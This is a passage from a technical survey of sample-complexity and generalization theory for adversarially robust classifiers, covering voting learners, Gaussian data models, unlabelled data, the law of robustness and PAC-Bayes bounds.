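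Hanneke and Shaeiri build a separate vote on the first $t$ examples for each $t$ from about $n/4$ to $n-1$, then take a majority over these votes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the robust risk of the result is at most a constant times $(V+\log(1/\delta))/n$. No learner can improve on this rate for all perturbation maps, because one of those maps allows the attacker no changes, and the problem is then ordinary learning, which already requires this many examples.

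### When no classifier is perfect

In the agnostic case, the best robust risk in the class, $R^*$, may be above zero. Robust ERM then makes errors even on the examples it was trained on, and the last counting step no longer works. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead compare the examples in a random subset with those outside it.

On the examples inside the subset, robust ERM makes no more robust errors than any other classifier in the class. The number of errors at the points $z_i$ outside the subset minus the number inside is a sum with random signs, so the ordinary Rademacher complexity of the class at these fixed points bounds its average. The leave-one-out loss on each example is the share of voters that the attacker can fool. The total loss therefore exceeds the smallest possible number of robust training errors by at most order $\sqrt{Vn}$.

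A further refinement, together with a change to the learner, gives the optimal rate. The learner keeps the share of votes for + as a score and uses held-out examples to choose the threshold above which it predicts +. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(\hat h)\le R^*+C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(V+\log(1/\delta))}{n}}+\frac{V+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

for some constant $C$. When $R^*=0$, this is the realizable rate. Otherwise the excess risk shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. Montasser handles the agnostic case by a general reduction to the realizable one, which costs an extra factor of $\log n$ in the excess risk.

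An attacker can therefore raise $R^*$ greatly, but can't increase the worst-case number of examples needed to approach $R^*$ by more than a constant factor. This limit concerns the hardest distribution for each problem, so it is compatible with proofs that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning for certain Gaussian distributions.

### How many classifiers the vote needs

The exact vote in the counting proof runs over $2^n$ subsets. A random sample of voters is enough if its vote share is close to the full vote share at every input, which takes on the order of $V^*$ voters. Montasser's learner calls robust ERM $O(V^*+\log(1/\delta))$ times, and the calls can run in parallel. For linear classifiers on CIFAR-10, $V^*$ is about 3,000, so even this simple class could require thousands of robust training runs. In the worst case, a class with $V=20$ has a $V^*$ of about two million.

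Montasser also proves that a learner with access to the class only through robust ERM sometimes needs at least $V^*$ calls. For every $V$ and every sample size, there is a collection of classes with $V^*=2^{V+1}-1$ such that any learner making fewer than $V^*$ calls has, on at least one of them, robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, even though a classifier with zero robust risk exists.

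For example, when $V=1$, $V^*=3$ and the learner calls robust ERM twice. The class is so large that the target, which is the perfect classifier, is almost certainly not one of the two classifiers robust ERM returns. In that case, the construction contains a pair of inputs with the following predictions.

| Classifier | Input $a$ | Input $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| First returned | − | − |
| Second returned | + | + |
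| Target | + | − |

Each returned classifier gives $a$ and $b$ the same label, but the attacker can present $a$ when the true label is + and $b$ when it is −. Montasser hides which input is which by shuffling the inputs at random within many separate blocks, most of which contain no training examples. Any rule for combining the returned classifiers is then wrong about half the time. For larger $V$, such a pair exists for any $V^*-1$ returned classifiers, but the construction has no such pair for $V^*$ of them.

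More training data doesn't help, because the learner lacks information about the class, not the distribution. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a vote over three ERMs is optimal. The theorem does not apply to a learner that knows the full class and can evaluate classifiers that robust ERM never returned.

### What the voting theorems assume

The 2026 guarantees hold for every distribution and every perturbation map. Like the earlier bounds, they assume that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution and that the attacker stays within the stated perturbation sets. They also depend on four other conditions.

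- The class has finite VC dimension. For the rate to be useful, $V$ must also be well below the number of training examples, which is rarely true of deep networks.
- The learner knows the perturbation map.
- Robust ERM is exact and deterministic. It finds a true minimiser of the empirical robust zero-one risk over the whole class.
- The output is a vote, which usually lies outside the class.

The papers also impose technical conditions which ensure that the probabilities in the proofs are well defined.

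Exact robust ERM is the hardest condition to meet with neural networks. The counting proof relies on it to conclude that a classifier trained on example $i$ is correct at $z_i$. After adversarial training with PGD, a network may resist the attacks used in training and still fail at another point of $B(x_i)$. An error at $z_i$ would then no longer imply that example $i$ was missing from the subset, so the count of subsets would no longer hold. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether votes over adversarially trained networks reduce the robust gap in practice, but they report no experiments.

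The last condition can sometimes be relaxed. The projection number of a class is the smallest $k\ge2$ such that, for any finite collection of classifiers in the class, some member of the class agrees with their majority vote wherever fewer than a fraction $1/k$ of them dissent. When this number is finite, Hanneke and Shaeiri give a proper learner that needs on the order of $(kV\log k+\log(1/\delta))/\eta$ examples in the realizable case. The class on which every proper learner fails has no finite projection number, because a vote over many of its classifiers can be nearly unanimous at every private point even though each member of the class contradicts that vote at its own private point.

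### Tolerance and the rate for a fixed attack

Before 2026, one way to avoid the exponential sample size was to ask for less. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2022) compares the learner with the best classifier in the class under a stronger attack than the one the learner itself faces. If the real attacker has radius $r$, the comparison uses radius $(1+\tau)r$ for some tolerance τ > 0, and the goal is

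$$R_{r}(\hat h)\;\le\;\inf_{h\in F}R_{(1+\tau)r}(h)+\eta,$$

where the subscript gives the radius of the attack. In the one-dimensional example from the first section, the best threshold has robust risk 0.25 at radius 0.5 and 0.30 at radius 0.6. A learner with a tolerance of 20% may therefore have a robust risk of $0.30+\eta$ at radius 0.5, while the usual definition allows only $0.25+\eta$.

The best earlier sample size in this setting, which Montasser credits to *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025), is about $V\,(\log V+d\log(1+1/\tau))/\eta$ for inputs in $d$ dimensions. Here $d\log(1+1/\tau)$ is roughly the logarithm of the number of balls of radius $\tau r$ needed to cover a ball of radius $r$, so it corresponds to $\log k$ for finite perturbation sets. With $d=3072$ and $\tau=0.1$, this term is about 7,400. Montasser's bound removes it and needs no tolerance.

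Tolerance may still allow simpler learners. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite earlier work in which a tolerant version of robust ERM succeeds under extra geometric conditions. They also cite "almost proper" learners that succeed without those conditions. Fully proper learning remains impossible in general, even with tolerance and $V=1$.

The rate $V/\eta$ is optimal only if it has to hold for every perturbation map. For a particular class and attack, learning can require far fewer examples. Montasser and colleagues give an extreme example in which the class contains all classifiers, so $V$ is infinite, and the attacker may replace any input with any other. Only a constant classifier is robust to this attacker, so in the realizable case one labeled example is enough to determine which constant to predict.

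For a fixed class and attack, the largest number of examples whose entire perturbation sets the class can label in every possible way is a lower bound, up to constants, on the number of examples robust learning requires. But this number can be zero even when robust learning is impossible, as Montasser and colleagues show by constructing such a class and attack. Hanneke and Shaeiri list the optimal rate for a fixed class and attack as an open problem, with a conjectured answer in terms of a different combinatorial dimension.

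## What is assumed about the data

The guarantees for voting hold for every distribution, so they describe the hardest case. For a single specified distribution, the standard and robust errors often have formulas, and we can calculate how many examples standard and robust learning each need. The two numbers can differ greatly.

### Two Gaussian classes

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed two spherical Gaussian clouds, one for each class. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

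$$x=y\theta+\sigma g,$$

where the entries of $g$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The mean has norm $\|\theta\|_2=\sqrt d$, so a typical coordinate of it has size 1. The noise level is $\sigma=c\,d^{1/4}$ for a small constant $c$, and the attacker may move each coordinate by up to ε, a constant no larger than ¼. In high dimensions the noise swamps the signal in any one coordinate, but all $d$ coordinates together identify the class.

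The learner averages the inputs after multiplying each by its label, $w=\frac1n\sum_iy_ix_i$, and predicts the sign of $\langle w,x\rangle$. If $\bar\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds $t$, the two error rates are

$$\bar\Phi\Big(\frac{\langle w,\theta\rangle}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\Big)\quad\text{and}\quad\bar\Phi\Big(\frac{\langle w,\theta\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\Big).$$

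Suppose every entry of θ is 1. Each weight is then 1 plus noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt n$. In $\langle w,\theta\rangle$ the noise mostly cancels, which leaves about $d$. In $\|w\|_1$ it can't cancel, because the absolute values add up, and when the noise dominates the sum is about $0.8\,d\sigma/\sqrt n$. The average robust margin is therefore positive only if

$$n>0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2=0.64\,c^2\varepsilon^2\sqrt d.$$

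With $d=10^8$, σ = 50 and ε = ¼, the learning rule has an error of about 0.003% without an attack when trained on one example. Under attack, its error is 75% when trained on 100 examples and 0.2% when trained on 120.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that no other learner can succeed with far fewer examples. They draw θ from a standard Gaussian. After $n$ examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is a shrunken average $\bar z$, whose entries have standard deviation $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$. If no entry exceeds ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract $\bar z$ from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Given what the learner has seen, the two classes then have the same distribution, so every classifier has an expected error of at least ½. The largest of $d$ Gaussian entries is about $\sqrt{2\ln d}$ standard deviations, which gives a lower bound of order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt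 d/\log d$ examples. In the numerical case, every learner given four examples has an expected robust error of at least 48%.

Real images don't fit this model exactly, since pixel values are bounded and neighbouring pixels are correlated. Schmidt and colleagues tested the model's qualitative prediction by training networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 house-number images. On all three, the networks needed many more images to reach a given accuracy with an attacker than without one. As the training set grew, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did, though only SVHN was large enough to show this.

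These experiments do not test the factor $\sqrt d$. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) rescales the model so that standard learning takes $n_0$ examples instead of one. Robust learning then takes about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ times as many, which is substantially more only if $d$ is much larger than $n_0/\varepsilon^4$. For CIFAR-10, which has 3072 dimensions, $n_0$ would have to be far below 192 even with ε = ½, the largest value the paper allows. Good standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 takes many more images than that, so the model doesn't explain the extra data that robust learning needs there.

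### Pixels that are nearly black or white

In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, each coordinate of the input $x$ and of the mean vector $\theta$ is +1 or −1. If $x$ has label $y$, each of its coordinates matches the corresponding coordinate of $y\theta$ with probability ½ + $\tau$, where $\tau=c\,d^{-1/4}$. One example is again enough for good standard accuracy.

For a linear classifier, the average margin without an attack is at most $2\tau\|w\|_1$, and the attack reduces it by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so no linear classifier has a positive average margin under attack once ε exceeds 2τ. For attacks of order τ, linear learners need about $\sqrt d$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor. A nonlinear classifier can first round each coordinate to +1 or −1, which undoes any attack with ε < 1, so a single example is also enough for robust accuracy.

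MNIST images are close to this model because most of their pixels are nearly black or white. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed thresholding filters, the network needed significantly fewer training images for robust accuracy. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take intermediate values. The assumption is easy to check with a histogram of pixel values, which correctly predicts whether thresholding helps on these two datasets.

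### Why the Gaussian result is compatible with the voting theorem

Hanneke and Shaeiri contrast the Gaussian model with their theorem, which concerns the hardest distribution. When some linear classifier is perfectly robust, learning a linear classifier with a robust risk of $\eta$ on that distribution takes on the order of $d/\eta$ examples, with or without an attacker.

The Gaussian distribution is far easier than the worst case. Its standard task takes one example and its robust task takes about $\sqrt d$, both well below $d/\eta$. In the numerical case with η = 0.01, the two tasks take 1 and about 100 examples, while the worst-case figure is of order $10^{10}$. An attacker can thus make an easy problem require about 100 times as many examples without making it harder than the hardest standard problem. The voting theorem doesn't guarantee that a sample just large enough for standard accuracy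 on a particular distribution is also large enough for robust accuracy on it.

### The sharp Gaussian rate

Schmidt and colleagues asked how many examples are needed to reach 1% error, which in their model is far above the smallest achievable error. In *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) studied how quickly robust error approaches its smallest achievable value as the number of examples grows. They allow any covariance matrix Σ and any closed, convex, symmetric perturbation set.

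For Gaussian classes with means ±μ, the best attack-resistant classifier is the best ordinary classifier for a pair of classes whose means are closer together. Let $z$ be the permitted perturbation that minimises the distance $\|\mu-z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, where this norm measures distance in units of the noise. The adversarial signal-to-noise ratio is

$$r=2\|\mu-z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},$$

and the smallest robust error is $\bar\Phi(r/2)$. With $n$ examples, the optimal excess risk is

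$$e^{-(1/8+o(1))r^2}\,\frac dn,$$

where $o(1)$ vanishes as $r$ grows. The standard task has the same rate with $z=0$.

The ordinary signal-to-noise ratio does not determine $r$. Dan and colleagues compare two choices of μ, both of norm 6, with Σ equal to the identity and an ℓ∞ attack of radius $6/\sqrt d$. If all entries of μ are equal, the attacker can move both class means to zero, and the smallest robust error is ½. If μ has one nonzero entry, the attack has little effect in high dimensions, and the smallest robust error is about one in a billion.

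For an ℓ2 attack with identity covariance, the robust excess risk is larger than the standard one by a factor of about $e^{\varepsilon\|\mu\|_2-\varepsilon^2/2}$. With $\|\mu\|_2=6$, the factor is 1.8 for ε = 0.1 and 245 for ε = 1. The increase depends on ε times the signal strength $\|\mu\|_2$, and it can be almost zero for a small attack.

Dan and colleagues reach the optimal rate by estimating μ and Σ and then solving for $z$. The averaging rule of Schmidt and colleagues generally does not reach it, because with unlimited data the rule converges to the best standard classifier. μ and Σ can be estimated from images, but $r$ determines the robust error only when the classes are Gaussian, and Dan and colleagues report only simulations.

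### Unlabelled examples

The extra examples in the Gaussian model need not have labels. Carmon and colleagues analyse self-training, in which the learner fits the averaging rule to $n_0$ labelled examples, uses it to label the unlabelled ones, and then averages those. The first classifier mislabels at most about a third of inputs, so the wrong labels cancel only part of the signal in the second average and leave at least a sixth of it, while the noise vanishes as the number of examples grows. They prove that $288\,n_0\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ unlabelled examples bring the robust error down to 0.1%. With labels, the constant is 4 instead of 288.

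Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, give a more general reason why unlabeled data can help. They split the robust risk into the ordinary error and a stability term, which measures how often an attack changes the prediction. Estimating the stability term requires no labels.

Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10, taken from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 was drawn from. Robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 rose to 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the training method they built on. On SVHN, they removed the labels from 531,000 extra images to compare unlabelled with labelled data. The unlabelled images raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, and restoring the true labels added at most one more point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) likewise found that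 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled ones.

The theory assumes that the unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. If only a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabelled inputs are relevant and the rest are pure noise, the learner needs $1/\alpha$ times as many relevant inputs and $1/\alpha^2$ times as many unlabelled inputs in total. For example, if half are noise, it needs four times as many in total.

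### When more data widens a gap

*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves that extra data can increase the test loss of an adversarially trained model minus that of a standard one, both measured without an attack. The paper calls this difference the "cross generalization gap", which is distinct from the robust generalization gap.

The effect appears even with one feature. Let $yx$ have mean μ > 0 and standard deviation σ, let the loss be $-ywx$, and restrict $w$ to the interval from −1 to 1. Let $\bar x$ be the average of $y_ix_i$. Standard training sets $w$ to the sign of $\bar x$. Robust training minimises $-w\bar x+\varepsilon|w|$, so it sets $w$ to the same value if $|\bar x|>\varepsilon$ and to zero otherwise. The table gives average values for μ = 1, σ = 2 and ε = 0.9.

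| Training examples | Cross generalization gap | Robust generalization gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 1.31 |
| 25 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

With few examples, $\bar x$ is so noisy that both methods often produce a poor weight. With 25, standard training nearly always gives the weight the right sign, but $\bar x$ still falls below ε about 40% of the time, and robust training then sets the weight to zero. Robust training uses the feature reliably only with many more examples. If ε exceeds μ, robust training eventually sets the weight to zero, and the cross gap approaches μ. Chen and colleagues print 2μ, but this would require a weight of −1, which has a higher robust training loss than zero. The robust generalization gap shrinks throughout, as the uniform-convergence bounds predict.

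Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, study the clean test loss of the adversarially trained model by itself. They report that more data helps when ε is small and eventually hurts when ε is at least μ. Slightly below μ, they report a middle regime where the loss falls, rises and falls again. That regime cannot occur in the model as they state it. For one feature, the average robust weight is

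$$\Phi\Big(\frac{(\mu-\varepsilon)\sqrt n}{\sigma}\Big)+\Phi\Big(\frac{(\mu+\varepsilon)\sqrt n}{\sigma}\Big)-1,\qquad \Phi=1-\bar\Phi,$$

which rises with $n$ whenever ε < μ, so the loss only falls. The result for strong attacks survives, and they prove a similar one for the zero-one loss in a two-dimensional problem.

An attack is strong here if it can erase a feature's average difference between the classes. One can measure that difference for individual pixels, but a network combines pixels into its own features, and neither paper measures it for those features.

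### Separated classes

The classes overlap slightly in the Gaussian model, but in many image datasets they appear to be separated. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a measurement by Yang and colleagues, who found a separation of 0.212 for CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm, nearly seven times the usual attack radius of 8/255. The true separation may be smaller, because the measurement covers only the images in the dataset, and additional images can reduce the separation but never increase it.

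If the classes $A$ and $B$ are at least 2ε apart, a perfectly robust classifier exists. It predicts the sign of

$$f(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,B)-\mathrm{dist}(x,A)}{\mathrm{dist}(x,A)+\mathrm{dist}(x,B)},$$

and this function changes by at most $1/\varepsilon$ per unit of distance. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, asked how large a ReLU network must be to represent such a classifier. Fitting $n$ separated training examples robustly takes only about $nd$ weights, up to logarithms. Being robust on new data can take a number of weights exponential in $d$, even when a linear classifier separates the classes perfectly.

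The following construction shows how this can happen. It starts with a grid of at least $3^{d-1}$ points on a flat boundary, with at least three positions along each of the boundary's $d-1$ directions. Each point gets an arbitrary label and is shifted slightly off the boundary, up for + and down for −. The flat boundary classifies all the shifted points correctly, and points with different labels are still far apart. But an attacker can push every point back to its grid position. A robust classifier must therefore give each grid position the label of its point, and a class of networks that can do so for every labelling has a VC dimension of at least $3^{d-1}$. The VC dimension of ReLU networks grows only polynomially with the number of weights, so the networks must be exponentially large in $d$.

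The theorem is thus another worst-case result. It proves that for some separated distributions, no network of moderate size can classify the data robustly, but it does not prove that images are among them. Li and colleagues show that if the data lie on a $k$-dimensional surface, a network of size exponential in $k$ is enough, and in the worst case necessary. They describe low intrinsic dimension as a popular belief about real data and do not measure it.

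Shi and colleagues avoid the exponential size by assuming that the target function is smooth, which excludes arbitrary labels on a fine grid. If the classes are also well separated and the attack is small, infinitely many networks have near-zero robust training error and good robust performance on new data. If the target is smooth enough, the number of weights need only be proportional to $n$. Their proof constructs these networks from knowledge of the distribution, so it does not imply that adversarial training finds one.

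### The law of robustness

A related argument concerns how many parameters a network needs to fit noisy data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke proved the result, known as the law of robustness, in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). Suppose a model from a class with $p$ parameters fits $n$ examples with an average squared error at least η below the noise level, which is the average variance of the label given the input. Then, up to constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant $L$, the fastest rate at which its output can change, satisfies

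$$L\;\gtrsim\;\eta\sqrt{\frac{nd}{c\,p}}.$$

A model that fits noise with a moderate $L$ therefore needs on the order of $nd$ parameters, which is about 154 million for CIFAR-10. Without a limit on $L$, about $n$ parameters can be enough to fit the data.

Besides noisy labels, the theorem assumes that small changes in the parameters change the function only slightly, and that the inputs satisfy $c$-isoperimetry. This means that every bounded function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ obeys

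$$\Pr\big[|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\big]\le 2\exp\Big(-\frac{dt^2}{2cL^2}\Big).$$

In high dimensions, a smooth function is then almost constant over typical inputs. But a model that fits below the noise level must vary with the noise in the labels. The probability that a fixed function correlates enough with that noise is at most about $e^{-\eta^2nd/(10^4cL^2)}$. A class with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions, up to logarithms in the exponent, so one of them can correlate enough only if $p$ is at least of order $\eta^2nd/(cL^2)$.

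Gaussian inputs of typical norm 1 satisfy isoperimetry with a constant $c$, as do uniform distributions on a sphere or a cube. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, shows that a product of Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails, doesn't satisfy it for any $c$. He proves the same bound under a weaker tail condition, but only if a complexity term of at least $p\ln(48/\eta)$ is no larger than $61n$. At $p=nd$, this restriction on the complexity term fails whenever $d$ is 16 or more. Without the restriction, he proves a weaker bound, which implies only that a smooth fit needs about $n\sqrt d$ parameters, or 2.8 million for CIFAR-10. He also constructs inputs for which the weakening is unavoidable.

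Nobody can verify isoperimetry from data, because it concerns every Lipschitz function, but a single function can refute it. Average brightness is a natural one to test. If all images are rescaled to a typical norm of 1, and the average brightness of an image has a standard deviation of a quarter of the typical pixel value, the definition requires $c\ge d/64$, which is 48 for CIFAR-10 and grows with resolution. This value cancels the $d$ in the law and leaves a bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$. Bubeck and Sellke also allow mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, so one could group images by brightness, but other large-scale patterns that vary between images would need groups too.

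*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), by Wu, Huang and Zhang, does not assume isoperimetry. For any distribution on a bounded set, it proves a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant $L$ of order $\eta\sqrt{n/p}$, and another of order $\eta n^{1/d}$ that holds for any number of parameters. For CIFAR-10, $n^{1/d}$ is only 1.004. The original law is also weak on CIFAR-10 once the constants are included. With Peter's constants and $c=1$, it implies $L\ge1$ only for classes with fewer than about 150 parameters.

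The law concerns training error and smoothness, not robust performance on new data. *Does Order Matter* connects the two for squared loss. If the noise level is $\sigma^2$, no function has a robust risk below $\sigma^2$. A function with ordinary training error $\hat R$ and Lipschitz constant $L$ has a robust training error of at most $(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\varepsilon)^2$ under an ℓ2 attack of radius ε. Therefore

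$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)-\hat R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)\;\ge\;\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\varepsilon\big)^2.$$

With $\sigma^2=0.25$, $\hat R=0.09$ and $L\varepsilon=0.1$, the robust gap is at least 0.09. At $\varepsilon=0$ the inequality gives 0.16, so the lower bound is largest when there is no attacker. The inequality proves that fitting noise causes a gap, but not that an attack makes the gap larger. The paper then combines it with the Rademacher bound and recovers the $n^{1/d}$ rate. Testing the noise assumption on images would require labelling the same or nearly identical images repeatedly, since a standard benchmark has only one label per image.

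### Benign overfitting in a vision transformer

Under other assumptions, fitting the training data almost perfectly does no harm, a phenomenon called benign overfitting. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove such a result in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* for a simplified transformer with one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer. The attention layer computes a weighted combination of the image's patches.

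Each example consists of a few patches with $d$ coordinates each. One patch contains a signal, $\mu_+$ or $\mu_-$ depending on the label, and the others contain Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_p^2$. The two signals are orthogonal and have the same norm $\|\mu\|_2$. The signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu\|_2}{\sigma_p\sqrt d}.$$

Training can lower the loss on an example by learning the signal it shares with many other examples or by memorising its noise. Over $n$ examples, the effect of learning the signal is of order $n\|\mu\|_2^2$ and that of memorising noise is of order $\sigma_p^2d$, so their ratio is $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$. The theorem has two cases for an attacker who may move each patch by up to ε in the ℓ2 norm.

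- If ε is at most of order $\|\mu\|_2/\log d_h$, where $d_h$ is the width of the attention layer, the attention learns to favour the signal patch. It is enough for $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ to be at least a constant.
- If ε is larger, up to a constant times $\|\mu\|_2$, the attention stays nearly uniform and the model behaves like a linear one. Then $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ must be at least of order $1/s$, where $s$ is the target for the robust training loss.

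In both cases the robust training loss falls to $s$, and for some constant $C$ the robust test error is at most

$$\exp\big(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2(1-\varepsilon/\|\mu\|_2)^2\big).$$

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no classifier has a robust error below ¼ once ε reaches $\|\mu\|_2$. A radius of $0.71\|\mu\|_2$ is already enough for an attacker to make the signal patches of both classes identical, because the midpoint between the two signals is that far from each. The robust error is then at least ½, so the second case can hold only for radii below $0.71\|\mu\|_2$.

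On synthetic data with 2 to 22 training examples, the boundary between low and high robust accuracy followed a constant value of $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$. For MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues rescaled each image to norm 5 and added Gaussian noise to set the signal-to-noise ratio. More images and less added noise improved robust accuracy, as predicted. But this method treats the whole original image as signal, so it does not measure the signal-to-noise ratio of natural images.

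The theorem also requires $d$ to grow faster than $n^2d_h/s^2$, a condition that image data does not meet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so $n^2$ alone is 2.5 billion, while each image has 3072 dimensions.

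## PAC-Bayes bounds, which depend on the weights that training found

Most of the bounds so far cover a whole class of networks, and the worst network in the class determines how large the bound is. PAC-Bayes bounds depend on how far the trained network's weights are from a guess made before the data arrived, and on how much its scores change when random noise is added to the weights. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that a guarantee holds with high probability and up to a small error.) The robust versions differ mainly in which attacks they cover.

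### A prior, a posterior and the divergence between them

The basic theorem concerns a classifier with random weights. Before the sample arrives, we choose a distribution $P$ over weights, called the prior. After training, we choose another distribution $Q$, the posterior, which may depend on the data in any way. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much $Q$ differs from $P$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb E_{w\sim Q}\ln\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}.$$

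For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for all $Q$ at once:

$$\mathbb E_{w\sim Q}R(f_w)\le\mathbb E_{w\sim Q}\hat R(f_w)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{n+1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

If the two threshold classifiers from the first section each have prior probability ½ and training returns one of them, the divergence is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.025.

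The proof has four steps.

1. For any function φ of the weights, $\mathbb E_Q\varphi\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\mathbb E_Pe^{\varphi}$.
2. Let φ be $n$ times the KL divergence between two coins whose chances of heads are $\hat R(f_w)$ and $R(f_w)$. For a fixed $w$, the average of $e^\varphi$ over samples is at most $n+1$. Since $P$ doesn't depend on the sample, this limit also holds after averaging over $P$.
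3. By Markov's inequality, $\mathbb E_Pe^\varphi$ is at most $(n+1)/\delta$ with probability at least 1 − δ. This step doesn't involve $Q$, which is why $Q$ may depend on the data.
4. The divergence between two coins is at least twice the squared difference of their chances, which turns the result into a bound on the gap.

Like the proof of the Rademacher theorem, this proof does not depend on how the loss is computed. It therefore applies unchanged to the robust loss, if we draw the weights first and then show them to the attacker.

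For neural networks, $P$ is usually a Gaussian centred at zero with standard deviation σ, and $Q$ is the same Gaussian centred at the trained weights $w$. The divergence is then $\|w\|_2^2/(2\sigma^2)$, and the bound can be below 1 only if the divergence is less than $2n$. With 50,000 examples and 500,000 weights, σ must be at least 1.6 times the size of a typical weight, and the network must still classify the training images correctly with that much noise added to its weights. A prior centred near the trained weights would allow less noise, but it would have to come from other data.

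### From random weights to a single network

Margins turn a bound for noisy weights into one for the trained network itself. Suppose that, with probability at least ½ over the noise $u$, no score changes by γ/4 or more on any possible input. The difference between two scores then changes by less than γ/2. Wherever the trained network is wrong, the noisy network has a margin below γ/2, and wherever the noisy network has a margin of at most γ/2, the trained one has a margin below γ. Applying the theorem to the noisy network at margin γ/2 gives

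$$R(f_w)\le\hat R_\gamma(f_w)+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+u\|P)+\ln(6n/\delta)}{n-1}},$$

where $\hat R_\gamma$ is the fraction of training examples with a margin of at most γ. The larger constant pays for discarding the noise draws that change the scores too much.

The next step is to find how much noise the network tolerates. Let $s_l$ be the spectral norm of the weight matrix $W_l$, and let $U_l$ be the noise added to it. If $\|U_l\|\le s_l/L$ in every layer, the scores on an input $x$ move by at most

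$$e\,\|x\|_2\prod_ls_l\,\sum_l\frac{\|U_l\|}{s_l}.$$

Doubling one layer's weights and halving another's leaves the output of a ReLU network unchanged, so the proof can assume that all layers have the same spectral norm. A Gaussian noise matrix has a spectral norm of order $\sigma\sqrt m$, up to a logarithm, which determines the largest permitted σ. Inserting that σ into the divergence gives the bound that Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro proved for networks without an attacker. Up to a constant,

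$$R(f)\le\hat R_\gamma(f)+\sqrt{\frac1n\Big[\frac{B^2L^2m\ln(Lm)\,\Phi}{\gamma^2}+\ln\frac{Ln}\delta\Big]},\qquad \Phi=\prod_ls_l^2\,\sum_l\frac{\|W_l\|_F^2}{s_l^2}.$$

Here $B$ is the largest input norm. The width $m$ must be at least the input dimension as well, because the first noise matrix has $d$ columns. (The robust papers below also divide the last logarithm by γ², which the proof does not justify when γ is above 1.)

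The constants in the proof are so large that, for networks with one hidden layer of at most 784 units on MNIST, the square root is about 80 even when γ is the largest margin that the norms allow. The covering argument of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, which Yin and colleagues used in their theorem for such networks, gave almost the same number, 79.

### Bounds for one attack at a time

When an attacker perturbs the inputs, noise in the weights also changes the attack, so the noisy and trained networks receive different inputs. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, by Farnia, Zhang and Tse, handles this for three attacks. The first is the fast gradient method (FGM), the ℓ2 version of FGSM. The second is the projected gradient method (PGM), which is PGD with $T$ steps of length α. The third, Wasserstein risk minimisation (WRM), has no fixed radius and maximises the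 loss minus a penalty of $\frac\lambda2\|x'-x\|_2^2$.

The proofs limit how far each attack moves when the weights change. They require the following:

- The activation function has a slope that changes gradually, as with the hyperbolic tangent. ReLU does not qualify.
- For FGM and PGM, the gradient of the loss has length at least κ at every point within ε of a possible input, for every network in the class.
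- No layer's spectral norm differs from the geometric mean by more than a fixed factor. Smooth activations do not allow the rescaling that removes this condition for ReLU.

The FGM bound has the same form as the one above, with $B+\varepsilon$ in place of $B$ and $\Phi(1+C)^2$ in place of Φ, where

$$C_{\mathrm{FGM}}=\frac{\varepsilon G}{\kappa},\qquad G=\prod_ls_l\,\sum_{l}\prod_{j\le l}s_j.$$

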